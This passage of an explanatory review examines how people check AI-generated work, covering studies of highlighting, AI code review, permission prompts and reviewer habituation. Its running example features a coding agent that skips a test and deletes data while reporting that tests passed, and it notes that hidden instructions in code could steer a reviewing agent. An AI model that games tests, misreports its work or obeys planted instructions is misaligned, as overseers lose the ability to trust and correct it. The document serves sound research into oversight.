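The statement comes from work that Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. When Loeffler first announced a version of it, the third part, the condition about 1, was missing, and two other mathematicians pointed out the problem. Lean gives every function a value everywhere, so it assigns ζ(1) a filler value, which happens to be about −0.98. If that value had been 0, the number 1 would have been a counterexample, and the formal statement would have been false whether or not the hypothesis itself is true. Even an expert can overlook a condition in a statement this short, but the short length also makes it practical for several people to read every word.

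People then had to make sure that the 17 million lines proved this statement and not a similar one. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they did it. They put the statement in its own file, which relied only on Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Two independent tools then confirmed that the statement matched the theorem in Alpöge's files exactly. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's version of the hypothesis, so nobody had to trust a definition that came with the proof.

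Lean code released with a proof doesn't always cover the paper's main claim. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians and Lean, discusses 290 AI-generated results that OpenAI released with such code. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is one of the paper's lesser results. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main theorem in these cases, but a reader who sees only that a paper has Lean code could easily assume that a computer has checked its main claim.

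A short statement can also depend on long definitions. Xena gives the example of a theorem that classifies the finite simple groups, for which the AI company Axiom has a proof in Lean. The statement takes only a few lines, but it relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blog's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully.

### Why most tasks have no such statement

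Mathematicians had agreed on what the Riemann hypothesis says long before anyone proved it, and Mathlib already contained the definitions. The team with the archive has neither advantage. It could still write one exact condition:

*Every task that was in the live database at the start is now in the archive or will stay in the live database, with its contents unchanged.*

Software could check this condition just before step 4 and stop the agent if it is false. That would prevent the data loss however the plan was worded, and the reviewer would need to understand only one sentence. But the team would first have to define "contents". If the definition leaves out comments and attachments, the check will pass and the agent will still lose them.

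The condition also covers only part of what the team wants. Users should still be able to search their remaining tasks, and nobody should be able to read other people's tasks in the archive. Each of these requirements needs its own condition, which somebody has to think of. A mathematical theorem is easier in this respect because its statement is the whole goal. An ugly or roundabout proof is still correct, but an agent that reaches its stated goal may have done damage on the way.

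Some goals also depend on facts outside the computer or on taste. In He and colleagues' travel task, the user asked for hotels at no more than 10,000 yen a night and a "Kyoto cultural experience". Software can compare a quoted price with the limit, though the hotel may later change the price. The traveller has to decide whether a tea ceremony or a temple tour is the right cultural experience.

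## Experiments on highlights, warnings and source links

When no short statement covers everything a team wants, someone has to inspect the work itself. Software can help by marking the places most likely to be wrong. A bright mark is easy to notice however long the document is, but it may draw attention away from errors the software didn't mark.

### When incomplete highlighting helps

Suppose a tool marks 70% of the errors in an agent's work. Without the marks, reviewers catch 50% of all errors. With them, they catch 60% of the marked errors, so their overall hit rate is

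0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × (hit rate for unmarked errors)

If they still catch half of the unmarked errors, the total is 57% and the tool helps. If they skim everything without a mark and catch only 20% of the unmarked errors, the total is 48%, which is worse than having no tool. The break-even hit rate for unmarked errors is

(50% − 0.7 × 60%) / 0.3 ≈ 27%

In general, if the tool marks a share m of the errors, it helps when

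m × (points gained on marked errors) > (1 − m) × (points lost on unmarked errors)

At 70% coverage, each point gained on marked errors offsets 2.3 points lost on unmarked ones, compared with only 0.7 points at 40% coverage. At 90% coverage, the reviewers in this example could ignore everything unmarked and still catch 54% of the errors.

To use this formula, an experimenter has to compare the same errors with and without marks, because a tool may mark mostly errors that people would have found anyway. The formula also leaves out false alarms and counts all errors as equally serious. In the to-do application, a tool might mark the skipped test but not the more harmful database command.

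### Highlights in generated code

A language model writes code one token (a word, a symbol or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for each possible next token. One simple highlighter marks tokens that had a low probability. But a new variable could have any of several sensible names, so the chosen name may have a low probability without being a mistake. A wrong token can also have a high probability.

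*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared this method with marking the tokens programmers were most likely to edit. Thirty employees of a large technology company each corrected three faulty programs written by Codex, an early code model from OpenAI. They had ten minutes per program and saw a different kind of display for each.

| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens likely to need editing |
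|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.28 min | 9.58 min | 8.61 min |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |

The low-probability marks often fell on correct code, such as the word that begins a function, and brought no significant benefit. People with the other marks were significantly faster than people with the low-probability ones. Their speed advantage over people with no highlights was less certain (p = 0.066), and the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The time limit may have hidden part of the gain, since 44% of participants with these marks reached it, compared with 70% in each of the other conditions.

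To build the better highlighter, Vasconcelos and colleagues asked other programmers to correct the same three programs, and marked the tokens that at least four out of six had changed. A real tool would lack this advantage, because it would have to predict edits to code that nobody has corrected yet.

The highlights probably didn't reduce how much programmers edited unmarked code. With the better highlighter, they left 87.1% of the unmarked tokens unchanged. Without highlights, they left about 87% of the comparable tokens unchanged (calculated from the averages in the paper). The figure for all tokens without highlights was lower, at 79.3%, because it includes the error-prone tokens that the highlighter would have marked. However, most of the errors were in marked tokens, so the unmarked code needed little fixing.

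Deleting a single marked character from one of the programs made it pass all the tests but left it wrong in one unusual case. Three of nine people with the better highlighter made this mistake, as did three of ten with low-probability marks and two of eleven with no marks. These numbers are too small to show whether the marks made the mistake more likely.

### Highlights for professional translators

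*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested highlights with translators who correct machine output professionally. Of the 42 translators in the study, 24 corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch in the main experiment. A quarter of these 24 saw no highlights. The others saw highlights from one of three sources: a model trained on human error labels, the translation model's own uncertainty, or edits three translators had made earlier.

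The researchers had planted 13 serious errors, such as a reversed negation or a changed number. Translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of these errors than translators without them. But no kind of highlight made translators consistently faster, and even highlights based on other translators' edits were only modestly better than automatic ones.

The highlights also seemed to change how much people edited, but in opposite directions for the two languages. Translators into Italian changed 5% of the text without highlights and 12% to 16% with them, while translators into Dutch changed 14% without and 9% to 11% with them. Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural differences may be involved. The difference could also be due to chance, because only three people per language worked without highlights, and one unusually cautious or thorough translator could have shifted the baseline.

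Most translators said the highlights hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, although the results for the planted errors suggest that they had. People may therefore underrate a tool as well as overrate one. Several translators also found the marks distracting because they often fell on correct text.

### Computer prompts in mammography

*Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging* reports that in 1998 the United States approved software that highlights suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays). By 2010, radiologists there used it for about 74% of mammograms, but large registry studies found no significant improvement in diagnostic accuracy.

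The likely reason is that these systems produced an average of one to two false prompts per case. According to *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, fewer than 1% of the mammograms in a screening programme show cancer. A radiologist would therefore see at least 100 false prompts for every case of cancer. Prompts also address only part of the problem, because radiologists overlook some cancers but notice and dismiss others.

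An early experiment with 19 radiologists, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection*, shows how prompts can appear to help. The radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 in which a cancer was found only after a mammogram had been judged normal. The values of d′ and c below are calculated from the percentages.

| | Without prompts | With prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of cancer cases that identified the cancer | 32.2% | 42.1% |
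| Readings of other cases that led to a recall | 16.9% | 23.9% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.71 | 0.45 |

The prompts led radiologists to detect more cancers, but sensitivity barely changed. The radiologists had mainly become more willing to recall women for further tests. A clinic could in principle get a similar result by asking radiologists to recall more women.

Laboratory experiments have found that people neglect what the software doesn't mark. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) describes earlier work in which untrained volunteers searched mammograms for cancers. The volunteers missed more cancers when the software marked the wrong place or marked nothing than when they searched without it. Their hit rate for unmarked cancers fell, as it does for unmarked errors in the break-even calculation.

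### Showing prompts after a first look

One possible remedy is to hide the prompts until people have searched for themselves. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022), students looked at 1,000 mammograms in each condition, 10% of which contained a cancer. When there was a cancer, the prompt marked it in 60% of cases, marked the wrong place in 20%, and was absent in 20%.

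In the first experiment, the prompts either appeared immediately or were available on request after an initial answer. Students missed fewer cancers with immediate prompts than with optional ones (26% vs. 32%) but raised more false alarms (30% vs. 17%). Overall sensitivity (d′) was about the same. When the prompts were optional, students asked for them in only 34% of cases, and many therefore didn't benefit from a correct one.

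In the second experiment, students always answered once before the prompts appeared and again afterward. They missed fewer cancers than with immediate prompts, especially when the prompt was in the wrong place, and raised no more false alarms. This is the most encouraging result for any way of presenting prompts, but part of the gain may come from looking at every image twice. A fairer comparison would also give people with immediate prompts a second look.

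Delayed prompts may also have a drawback. Kunar cites eye-tracking research in which people searched less of an image when they knew that prompts would follow. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, however, argues for delaying prompts so that radiologists can complete their usual systematic search before the software can influence it. A similar design for code review would ask for the reviewer's comments before showing any highlights.

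### Warnings that the prompts can be wrong

Kunar and Watson tested whether warnings reduce the neglect. In their first experiment, 20 people read that the prompts greatly help people find cancers, and another 20 read that the prompts could cause them to miss one. The warning, in bold red type, made no difference.

The second experiment used stronger messages, which also told people either to use the prompts or to ignore them. People given the strong warning raised fewer false alarms and missed fewer cancers when a prompt was in the wrong place. They still benefited from correct prompts. But half of the images in this experiment contained a mass. When Kunar and Watson reduced that to 10%, the warning still reduced false alarms but not misses.

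The third experiment is the most relevant to teams whose agents rarely make serious mistakes, and it suggests that a warning won't help reviewers catch more of those mistakes. The strong warning may also look more effective than it was, because the comparison group had instructions to use the prompts. A group with no message would show how much of the difference came from the warning.

In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) replaced the box on the image with a message beside it, partly because a box draws attention and hides the tissue underneath. They found that changes to the message's wording affected how well people detected cancers.

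### Starting from an AI-written review

An AI-written code review highlights parts of the code and comments on them. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested the effect of such reviews on 29 experienced developers. The developers reviewed Java and Python programs of 75 to 528 lines, in which the researchers had planted faults. They reviewed some programs from scratch, some starting from a GPT-4 review, and some starting from a simulated perfect AI review, which commented on every planted fault and nothing else.

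| | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults reported | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Issues reported per review, of any kind | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines that developers commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |

Developers who started from GPT-4's review reported more issues than developers without an AI review, but the additional ones were mostly minor. They did not find more of the planted faults, and as a group they commented on 23% fewer lines of code.

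GPT-4's reviews contained an average of 42% of the planted faults. If developers kept 90% to 100% of those, the break-even formula gives a rough estimate that they found only about 14% to 21% of the faults GPT-4 had missed, compared with half of all planted faults when they worked alone. GPT-4 may have missed the harder faults, which would explain part of the drop. Even so, the faults developers missed elsewhere appear to have offset their gain from the marked ones.

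Developers found the same share of planted faults whether or not they started from an AI review, so *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) overstates its evidence when it calls starting from one "counterproductive". The experiment is also too small to rule out a real effect in either direction, since its results are compatible with anything from half to twice the odds of finding a given fault.

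Even the complete review saved no time, because developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. Neither kind of AI review made them more confident. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after people have submitted their own comments. They didn't test this, but Kunar's second experiment gives some reason to expect it would help.

GPT-4 is an old model, and current AI reviewers probably find a larger share of faults, which makes it easier to pass the break-even point. But if human reviewers still concentrate on the AI's comments, they will rarely catch the faults the AI misses.

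### Links from a statement to its source

A display can link reviewers to the evidence as well as highlight where to look. *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes SymGen, a system that adds such links to text about structured data. In a report on a basketball game, for example, the model writes a reference to the field that contains the visiting team's city, and ordinary software replaces the reference with "Portland". When a reader points at a word or number in the finished text, the display shows which field it came from.

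In a sample of basketball summaries, over 99% of these references pointed to the right field. A simpler method, which searched the data for matching values afterwards, was right less than half the time. It often failed because the same number can appear in many places.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues then asked 60 people to check four summaries each, two with links and two without. To make a faulty summary, they replaced one reference with another whose value was slightly different, so the wrong number still matched the field it linked to. For example, a sentence might give a player 8 rebounds and link to a field for 8 assists. To catch the error, the reader had to notice the field's name as well as its value.

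People took 20% less time on average with source links, but were equally likely to find errors. With about 120 judgements in each condition, a difference of ten percentage points in accuracy could easily have gone unnoticed. People also reported 5% more confidence with links and found the task 14% easier.

Links like these could help someone review the to-do application. If the agent's claim that all tests passed linked to the output of the last test run, the reviewer could open the link and see "39 passed, 1 skipped". This would help only if the reviewer did open it and knew that a skipped test matters. Links also can't show what a summary leaves out, and the words around a correctly linked number can still be wrong.

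### When explanations reduce overreliance

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people make better decisions when an AI explains its answers, using three datasets and an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. People did better with the AI's help than either they or the AI did alone, but explanations did not increase this gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

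*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) proposes that such results occur because an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. A description of how the AI reached its answer may be clear and accurate without making the answer easier to check, and most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation. Solving a maze is an exception, because anyone can follow the marked path and see whether it crosses a wall.

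*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that people decide whether to check AI output by weighing the effort of engaging with the task against the benefit. If an explanation doesn't reduce that effort, there is no reason to expect it to reduce overreliance (accepting AI output that is wrong).

Suppose a reviewer thinks that an agent's report has a 5% chance of being wrong, and that missing the error would cost an hour of extra work. Checking is then worth up to

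0.05 × 60 minutes = 3 minutes

If the check takes five minutes, a reviewer who cares only about time will skip it. A source link that shortens the check to two minutes makes it worthwhile, but a page of the agent's reasoning that takes another four minutes to read doesn't.

This could explain why SymGen's links saved time without improving accuracy. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues paid participants for correct answers, so the participants probably checked the summaries even without links. Links might improve accuracy more for a busy reviewer who would otherwise skip the check. The theory also fits the success of Zhou and colleagues' graph, which made each step easy to check.

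The theory is easy to apply after the fact, however, because if an explanation fails to help, one can always say that it didn't make checking easy enough. To test the theory properly, experimenters would need to measure how long a check takes with each display, then use those times to predict which display will reduce overreliance.

### Confirmation bias

People who do check may still favour the AI's answer. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people each answered four two-choice questions. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. People first answered alone and then questioned GPT-3.5, knowing it was usually but not always right. Its initial answers were correct for three of each person's four questions.

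Accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, but people would have scored 75% by simply accepting the model's initial answers.

Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both possible answers before their conversation. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference in improvement wasn't statistically significant. These readers leaned less towards the model's initial answer and did better on the questions it had got wrong. The overall benefit was small because those questions made up only a quarter of the total. Each point of accuracy lost on the other questions would cancel three points gained on these.

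In a second study, people checked long GPT-4 answers by researching them online, and some also had guidance from the model on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Making information easier to find may not be enough to help people spot errors if they mainly notice what supports the answer they already have.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people outscored the unreliable model they consulted. They concluded that people's own knowledge probably contributed to the result. People who answer the questions they know and accept the model's answers to the rest can score higher than either they or the model would alone, even if they aren't good at spotting the model's errors. This strategy will help less as models learn more of what their reviewers know.

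### The baseline for human–AI combinations

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, with a Hedges' g (the difference between two conditions in standard deviations) of 0.64. But they did worse than whichever was better in the same experiment, the person alone or the AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

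Two tasks from one of these experiments illustrate the difference:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In the hotel review task, people were more accurate with the AI's help than without it, but less accurate than the AI alone. In the bird task, people and the AI together were more accurate than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern across experiments. They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

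Most of those experiments used AI systems from before the current generation, but experiments with newer systems have had similar results. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI help again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experimenters never measured how well the AI did alone.

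In the newer analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Explanations may have become more useful for checking, but they could also be persuading people to accept more of the AI's answers. If the AI is more accurate than the people it helps, this will raise their average score even if they also accept more of its mistakes.

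## Records from working teams and surveys of reviewers

A working team's records can't show how many errors its reviewers missed, as an experiment with planted errors can, because the team knows only about the errors that someone eventually finds. The records are still useful because they cover thousands of ordinary reviews and show how much reviewing people do outside a study.

### ARCTIC at Meta

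Meta's ARCTIC system compares what a developer wanted with what the agent did. Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026), in *From Code Review to Code Critique*, describe how it works:

1. A language model infers the developer's intent, meaning the reason for the change. It reads the conversation with the agent, any plan, the title and description of the change, and linked tasks, but not the code.
2. A model that sees the code, but not those documents, translates the diff back into a numbered list of what changed.
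3. A model compares the list with the intent and gives a "drift" score from 0 (perfect alignment) to 100. Unmet goals raise the score, as do unrequested changes that add risk. Helpful additions don't.
4. A component called Spotlight proposes regions of code to inspect, discards those that fail a second check, and shows the top few with reasons.

In the to-do application, the list would probably include "marks a test as skipped". Nobody requested that, so the score should rise. The faulty database command is harder to catch this way. If it is listed only as "deletes finished tasks", the description matches the developer's intent.

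On 118 changes that people had also scored, ARCTIC's drift score was off by 10 points on average. It recognised changes with no drift or extreme drift well, but put only about 35% of changes with moderate or significant drift in the right band.

Spotlight's results are weaker. Meta tested it on 298 changes, 208 of which had a real fault that a human reviewer had pointed out. At least one of Spotlight's top five regions was in the right place in 9.8% of the faulty changes, compared with 3.0% for Meta's earlier AI reviewer. By the break-even formula for highlights, if a tool marks 10% of errors, reviewers have to gain about nine points on marked errors for every point they lose on unmarked ones.

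Meta also measured how well Spotlight could tell which changes needed a comment. It was right for 59% of the 298 changes, but flagging every change would have been right for 70%. Maddila and colleagues emphasise that Spotlight flagged 2.4 times as many of the faulty changes as the earlier tool. The averages in the paper imply that it also flagged about 38% of the clean changes, compared with 5% for the earlier tool. That gives Spotlight a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.5 and the earlier tool 0.9, so Spotlight may have caught more faulty changes only because it flagged more changes overall. This calculation is rough, and Maddila and colleagues describe both tools as handling clean changes well. Spotlight may also have found real faults that the human reviewers missed, which the test would count as mistakes.

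### ARCTIC in daily use

Engineers approved 101 of the 112 intent summaries they rated (90.2%). This suggests that the summaries are usually accurate, but the figure excludes engineers who ignored the rating buttons, and an accurate summary doesn't necessarily help reviewers find faults.

Maddila and colleagues tested the drift score by comparing successive versions of 193 changes that all started with a score above 25. Scores fell by about 14.8 points when the author had seen the score and 9.0 points when the author hadn't (calculated from the reported difference of 5.76 and the overall average). Scores in both groups would probably have fallen somewhat anyway, because a noisy score chosen for being high tends to be lower the next time.

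The difference between the groups is also uncertain. Authors saw the score only if they had chosen to use the new interface, so those who saw it may have been more careful to begin with. The reported p-value of 0.026 comes from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.05, and a rank-based test gave 0.063. Even if the effect is real, a lower drift score means the code matches the inferred request better, not that it has fewer bugs.

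Meta then let some authors approve their own changes without a colleague's prior review if ARCTIC's signals looked good. Engineers later reverted 0.33% of these changes, compared with 0.17% of standard ones. Maddila and colleagues consider this acceptable for an early system and stress that nobody has attributed a defect to a self-reviewed change.

They don't report how many self-reviewed changes there were. A rate of 0.33% is one in 300, so the difference could come from one or two reverts. But ARCTIC had selected these changes because they looked safe, so they should have needed fewer reverts than average, not more. The absence of attributed defects is only weakly reassuring, because a defect counts only once someone finds it and traces it to the change.

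### Who reviews agents' pull requests

In popular open-source projects, most agent-written pull requests show no sign that a person reviewed them. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 such pull requests on GitHub. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, 22.7% were reviewed only by AI, and 15.9% had visible human participation.

The picture changes when they compare agent-written and human-written pull requests in the same projects:

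| | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| With visible human participation | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Reviewed only by people, as a share of those reviewed | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| Human comments that give an agent instructions | 25.9% | 1.6% |
| Other human review comments per pull request | 0.43 | 0.74 |

(The last row is calculated from the totals in the paper, and leaves out commands to automated tools.)

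People took part in reviews about equally often whether a person or an agent had written the code, so the low overall figure probably has more to do with which projects use agents than with neglect of agents' code. However, people made fewer direct comments on agents' work, and many of their comments told an agent what to do. An instruction such as "fix the null check" can follow a careful reading, so these counts don't measure how closely people examined the code. Duma and colleagues also had to count a pull request as unreviewed if someone read and approved it without commenting.

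*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, in which Zhong and colleagues found longer discussions of AI-written code, covers 278,790 conversations about specific lines of code, but only 6,519 involve a person reviewing an agent's code. In 17.5% of these, the code changed after the reviewer's first comments without any reply from an agent, compared with 47.6% for human-written code. The figure for agents' code is lower largely because about two thirds of those conversations continued with a reply from an agent. Of the conversations that ended at that first stage, roughly half led to a change for both kinds of code, so the gap is not good evidence that reviewers have less influence on agents' code.

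### Rising approval

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) asked whether people become less careful as they review more agent-written code. They followed 400 reviewers who submitted 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025. They compared the earlier and later halves of each reviewer's history, and also divided it into tenths.

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
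|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half to 36.8% in the second. It rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28% and didn't change for 20%.

Yu and colleagues think the best explanation is habituation, in which reviewers approve by reflex after many good experiences. They point out that approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general. They also found that the reviewers whose approval rate rose most tended to reduce their comments most.

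Better code would produce the same pattern, because a reviewer who finds less to criticise approves more and comments less. The companies behind the agents updated them during those seven months, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality. They found that approval followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the date, which counts against gradual improvement in the agents as the explanation. But each reviewer's experience grows as the months pass, so the two are hard to separate. The time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because of longer queues rather than longer reading.

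In signal detection terms, a higher approval rate could mean that faults are less common (lower prevalence), that reviewers need stronger evidence before they object (a higher criterion), or that they are worse at telling faulty work from sound work (lower sensitivity). Only the last two would indicate worse reviewing.

### Requests for permission

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code can ask the user for permission before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve commands by reflex.

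The approval rate alone can't show whether reviewers catch errors. If 97% of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of them. Users may reject plans more often because they want something different, even when the plans have no errors.

Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks, and during each session replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic now uses this check in place of most permission requests.

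The company used these results to justify a change to its product, and it does not report false alarm rates from the experiment. The testers also were not risking their own files. Those who reached 50 requests may have clicked quickly from the start, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline. But even if people caught twice as many dangerous commands when their own work was at risk, they would still approve nearly three quarters of them.

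Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips approval requests. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes earlier Anthropic data in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and experienced users gave the agent more freedom.

### What reviewers say they do

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, asking matching questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. Overall, 61.1% said they need more evidence before approving AI-written ones.

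| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Would block approval if some doubt remained | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Count their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would pause the review if ownership was unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

For AI-written code, respondents relied less on test coverage and gave higher priority to inspecting the tests and running the code themselves. These habits could expose the skipped test in the to-do application.

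*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, appears to use the same 239 people, so it isn't independent confirmation. Its respondents were willing to review AI-written work if it was limited in scope and came with a reason, evidence beyond automated tests, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code. The paper also describes a study by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of GitHub's 1,000 most popular projects. Of these policies, 74% required human involvement.

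The records seem to contradict these answers. In Yu and colleagues' data, reviewers approved agents' pull requests about 10 percentage points more often than human-written ones by June 2025. Duma and colleagues found fewer direct comments on agents' work. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, labelling code as AI-written didn't detectably change people's decisions.

This may partly reflect a difference between what people do and what they like to think they do. But the survey came later and involved different people, and the checks its respondents emphasise leave little trace. GitHub doesn't record whether a reviewer ran the program on a laptop or thought through an unusual case. To find out whether reviewers follow the standards they state, researchers would have to survey them and then track the same people's reviews.

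Surveys and review records also differ on what reviewers look for. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71% of developers said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Yet Zhong and colleagues classed only 17% of human reviewers' opening comments on agents' code as attempts to understand it, compared with 31% for human-written code. Reviewers may care just as much about intent but see little point in asking an agent about it.

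### The case for ending mandatory human review

If people approve most of what they see, one response is to stop asking them. Monperrus, in *The End of Code Review*, argues that AI agents should replace mandatory human review of routine changes. The argument has three parts:

1. Agents can meet every goal of code review, including finding defects and spreading knowledge, faster and at lower cost.
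2. Having agents write code and people review it doesn't work, because people can't keep up and end up approving plausible code without real scrutiny.
3. The few extra defects that people catch no longer justify the time and delay.

Under this proposal, people would still decide on high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must be responsible. For other changes, they would see at most a summary of what the reviewing agents agreed on.

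Anthropic's experiment supports the second part, though refusing a command is a quicker and simpler task than reviewing a pull request. The first part has less direct support. Monperrus cites agents' success at repairing known software faults, but repairing a reported fault is different from noticing an unreported one. Spotlight's low hit rate is also evidence against the first part, although Spotlight ran on Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models now outperform.

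The third part depends on how many defects people catch that agents miss. Monperrus leaves a controlled comparison of human and agent review to future research, so the claim that human review is no longer worthwhile is premature. An agent that reviews code may also share blind spots with the agent that wrote it. Monperrus recommends several independent reviewers, ideally based on different models, but this would help only to the extent that their mistakes differ. Monperrus also acknowledges that an attacker could hide instructions to the reviewing agent in the code, and that no complete defence exists.

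### Auditing what people understand

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) recommends that AI companies make sure people still understand the code and experiments used to build more advanced AI, and that they test this understanding. If nobody understands a flaw in that work, it could spread into later models.

In their proposal, independent auditors choose a piece of research, study it, and call in the people responsible at short notice. The meeting resembles an oral examination and might last up to 90 minutes. Contributors explain the design, how the code behaves and fails, why they made their main decisions, and what the results mean. They may use AI to find and display material but not to produce answers. At least one person must be able to answer questions about each important aspect, but nobody has to explain why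 a neural network behaves as it does. If the group fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the group fixes the gap.

Auditors would need to examine only a sample. If a share f of all contributions would fail, the chance that n random audits include at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

At a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance of catching at least one failure, but at a rate of 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. The method is therefore much better at detecting a general loss of understanding than at finding one badly understood component.

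Bodkin and colleagues analysed open-source AI projects from 224 organisations to show that reviewers' attention is declining. Between early 2024 and June 2026, human comments per thousand lines of code fell to 36% of their original rate for pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46% for others. But the median regular contributor was submitting 2.8 times as much code. Growth on that scale would have reduced the rate to about 35% even if reviewers had written as many comments as before. The decline is therefore compatible with reviewers making the same effort across far more code. Attention per line still fell, and that is the relevant measure if faults grow in proportion to the code.

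Nobody has piloted the audits. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that contributors might cram for them, that auditors who depend on a company for income or access might be lenient, and that companies racing each other might weaken the rules. People can also understand a piece of code well and still overlook a bug in it, so passing an audit wouldn't show that the code is correct.

The two proposals conflict less than their titles suggest, because a company could let agents review routine changes and still audit whether its staff understand the system as a whole. They differ on what to do without proof that AI review is reliable. Monperrus would accept AI review for most changes now, whereas Bodkin and colleagues see no reason to treat it as a substitute for human understanding until someone makes a strong case that it is safe.

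### Errors that nobody counts

Monperrus suggests judging automated review by its "escape rate", the share of defects that reach users despite approval. A team can calculate this only for defects that it knows about. Suppose two teams each review 1,000 changes, 50 of which are faulty:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes caught in review | 40 | 25 |
| Faulty changes approved | 10 | 25 |
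| Approved faults that someone finds later | 5 | 5 |
| Hit rate according to the team's records | 40 of 45 (89%) | 25 of 30 (83%) |
| True hit rate | 40 of 50 (80%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |

Both teams record five escaped defects, and their hit rates look similar, but team B misses two and a half times as many faults. Team B's weaker reviewing may help hide the problem, since people who haven't read the code closely are less likely to recognise its faults later. In the to-do application, users whose tasks vanish may assume they deleted them.

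This limits what we can learn from any of the records above. Meta's zero attributed defects, the rising approval rates and the falling comment rates could all occur with either good or bad reviewing. A team could learn more by having experts thoroughly re-examine a random sample of approved changes. If they checked 300 self-reviewed changes and found no faults, the true fault rate would probably be below 1% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval), assuming that the experts missed nothing. To compare two displays, the team could assign them to reviewers at random and re-examine a sample from each group.

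## When a clear display misleads the reviewer

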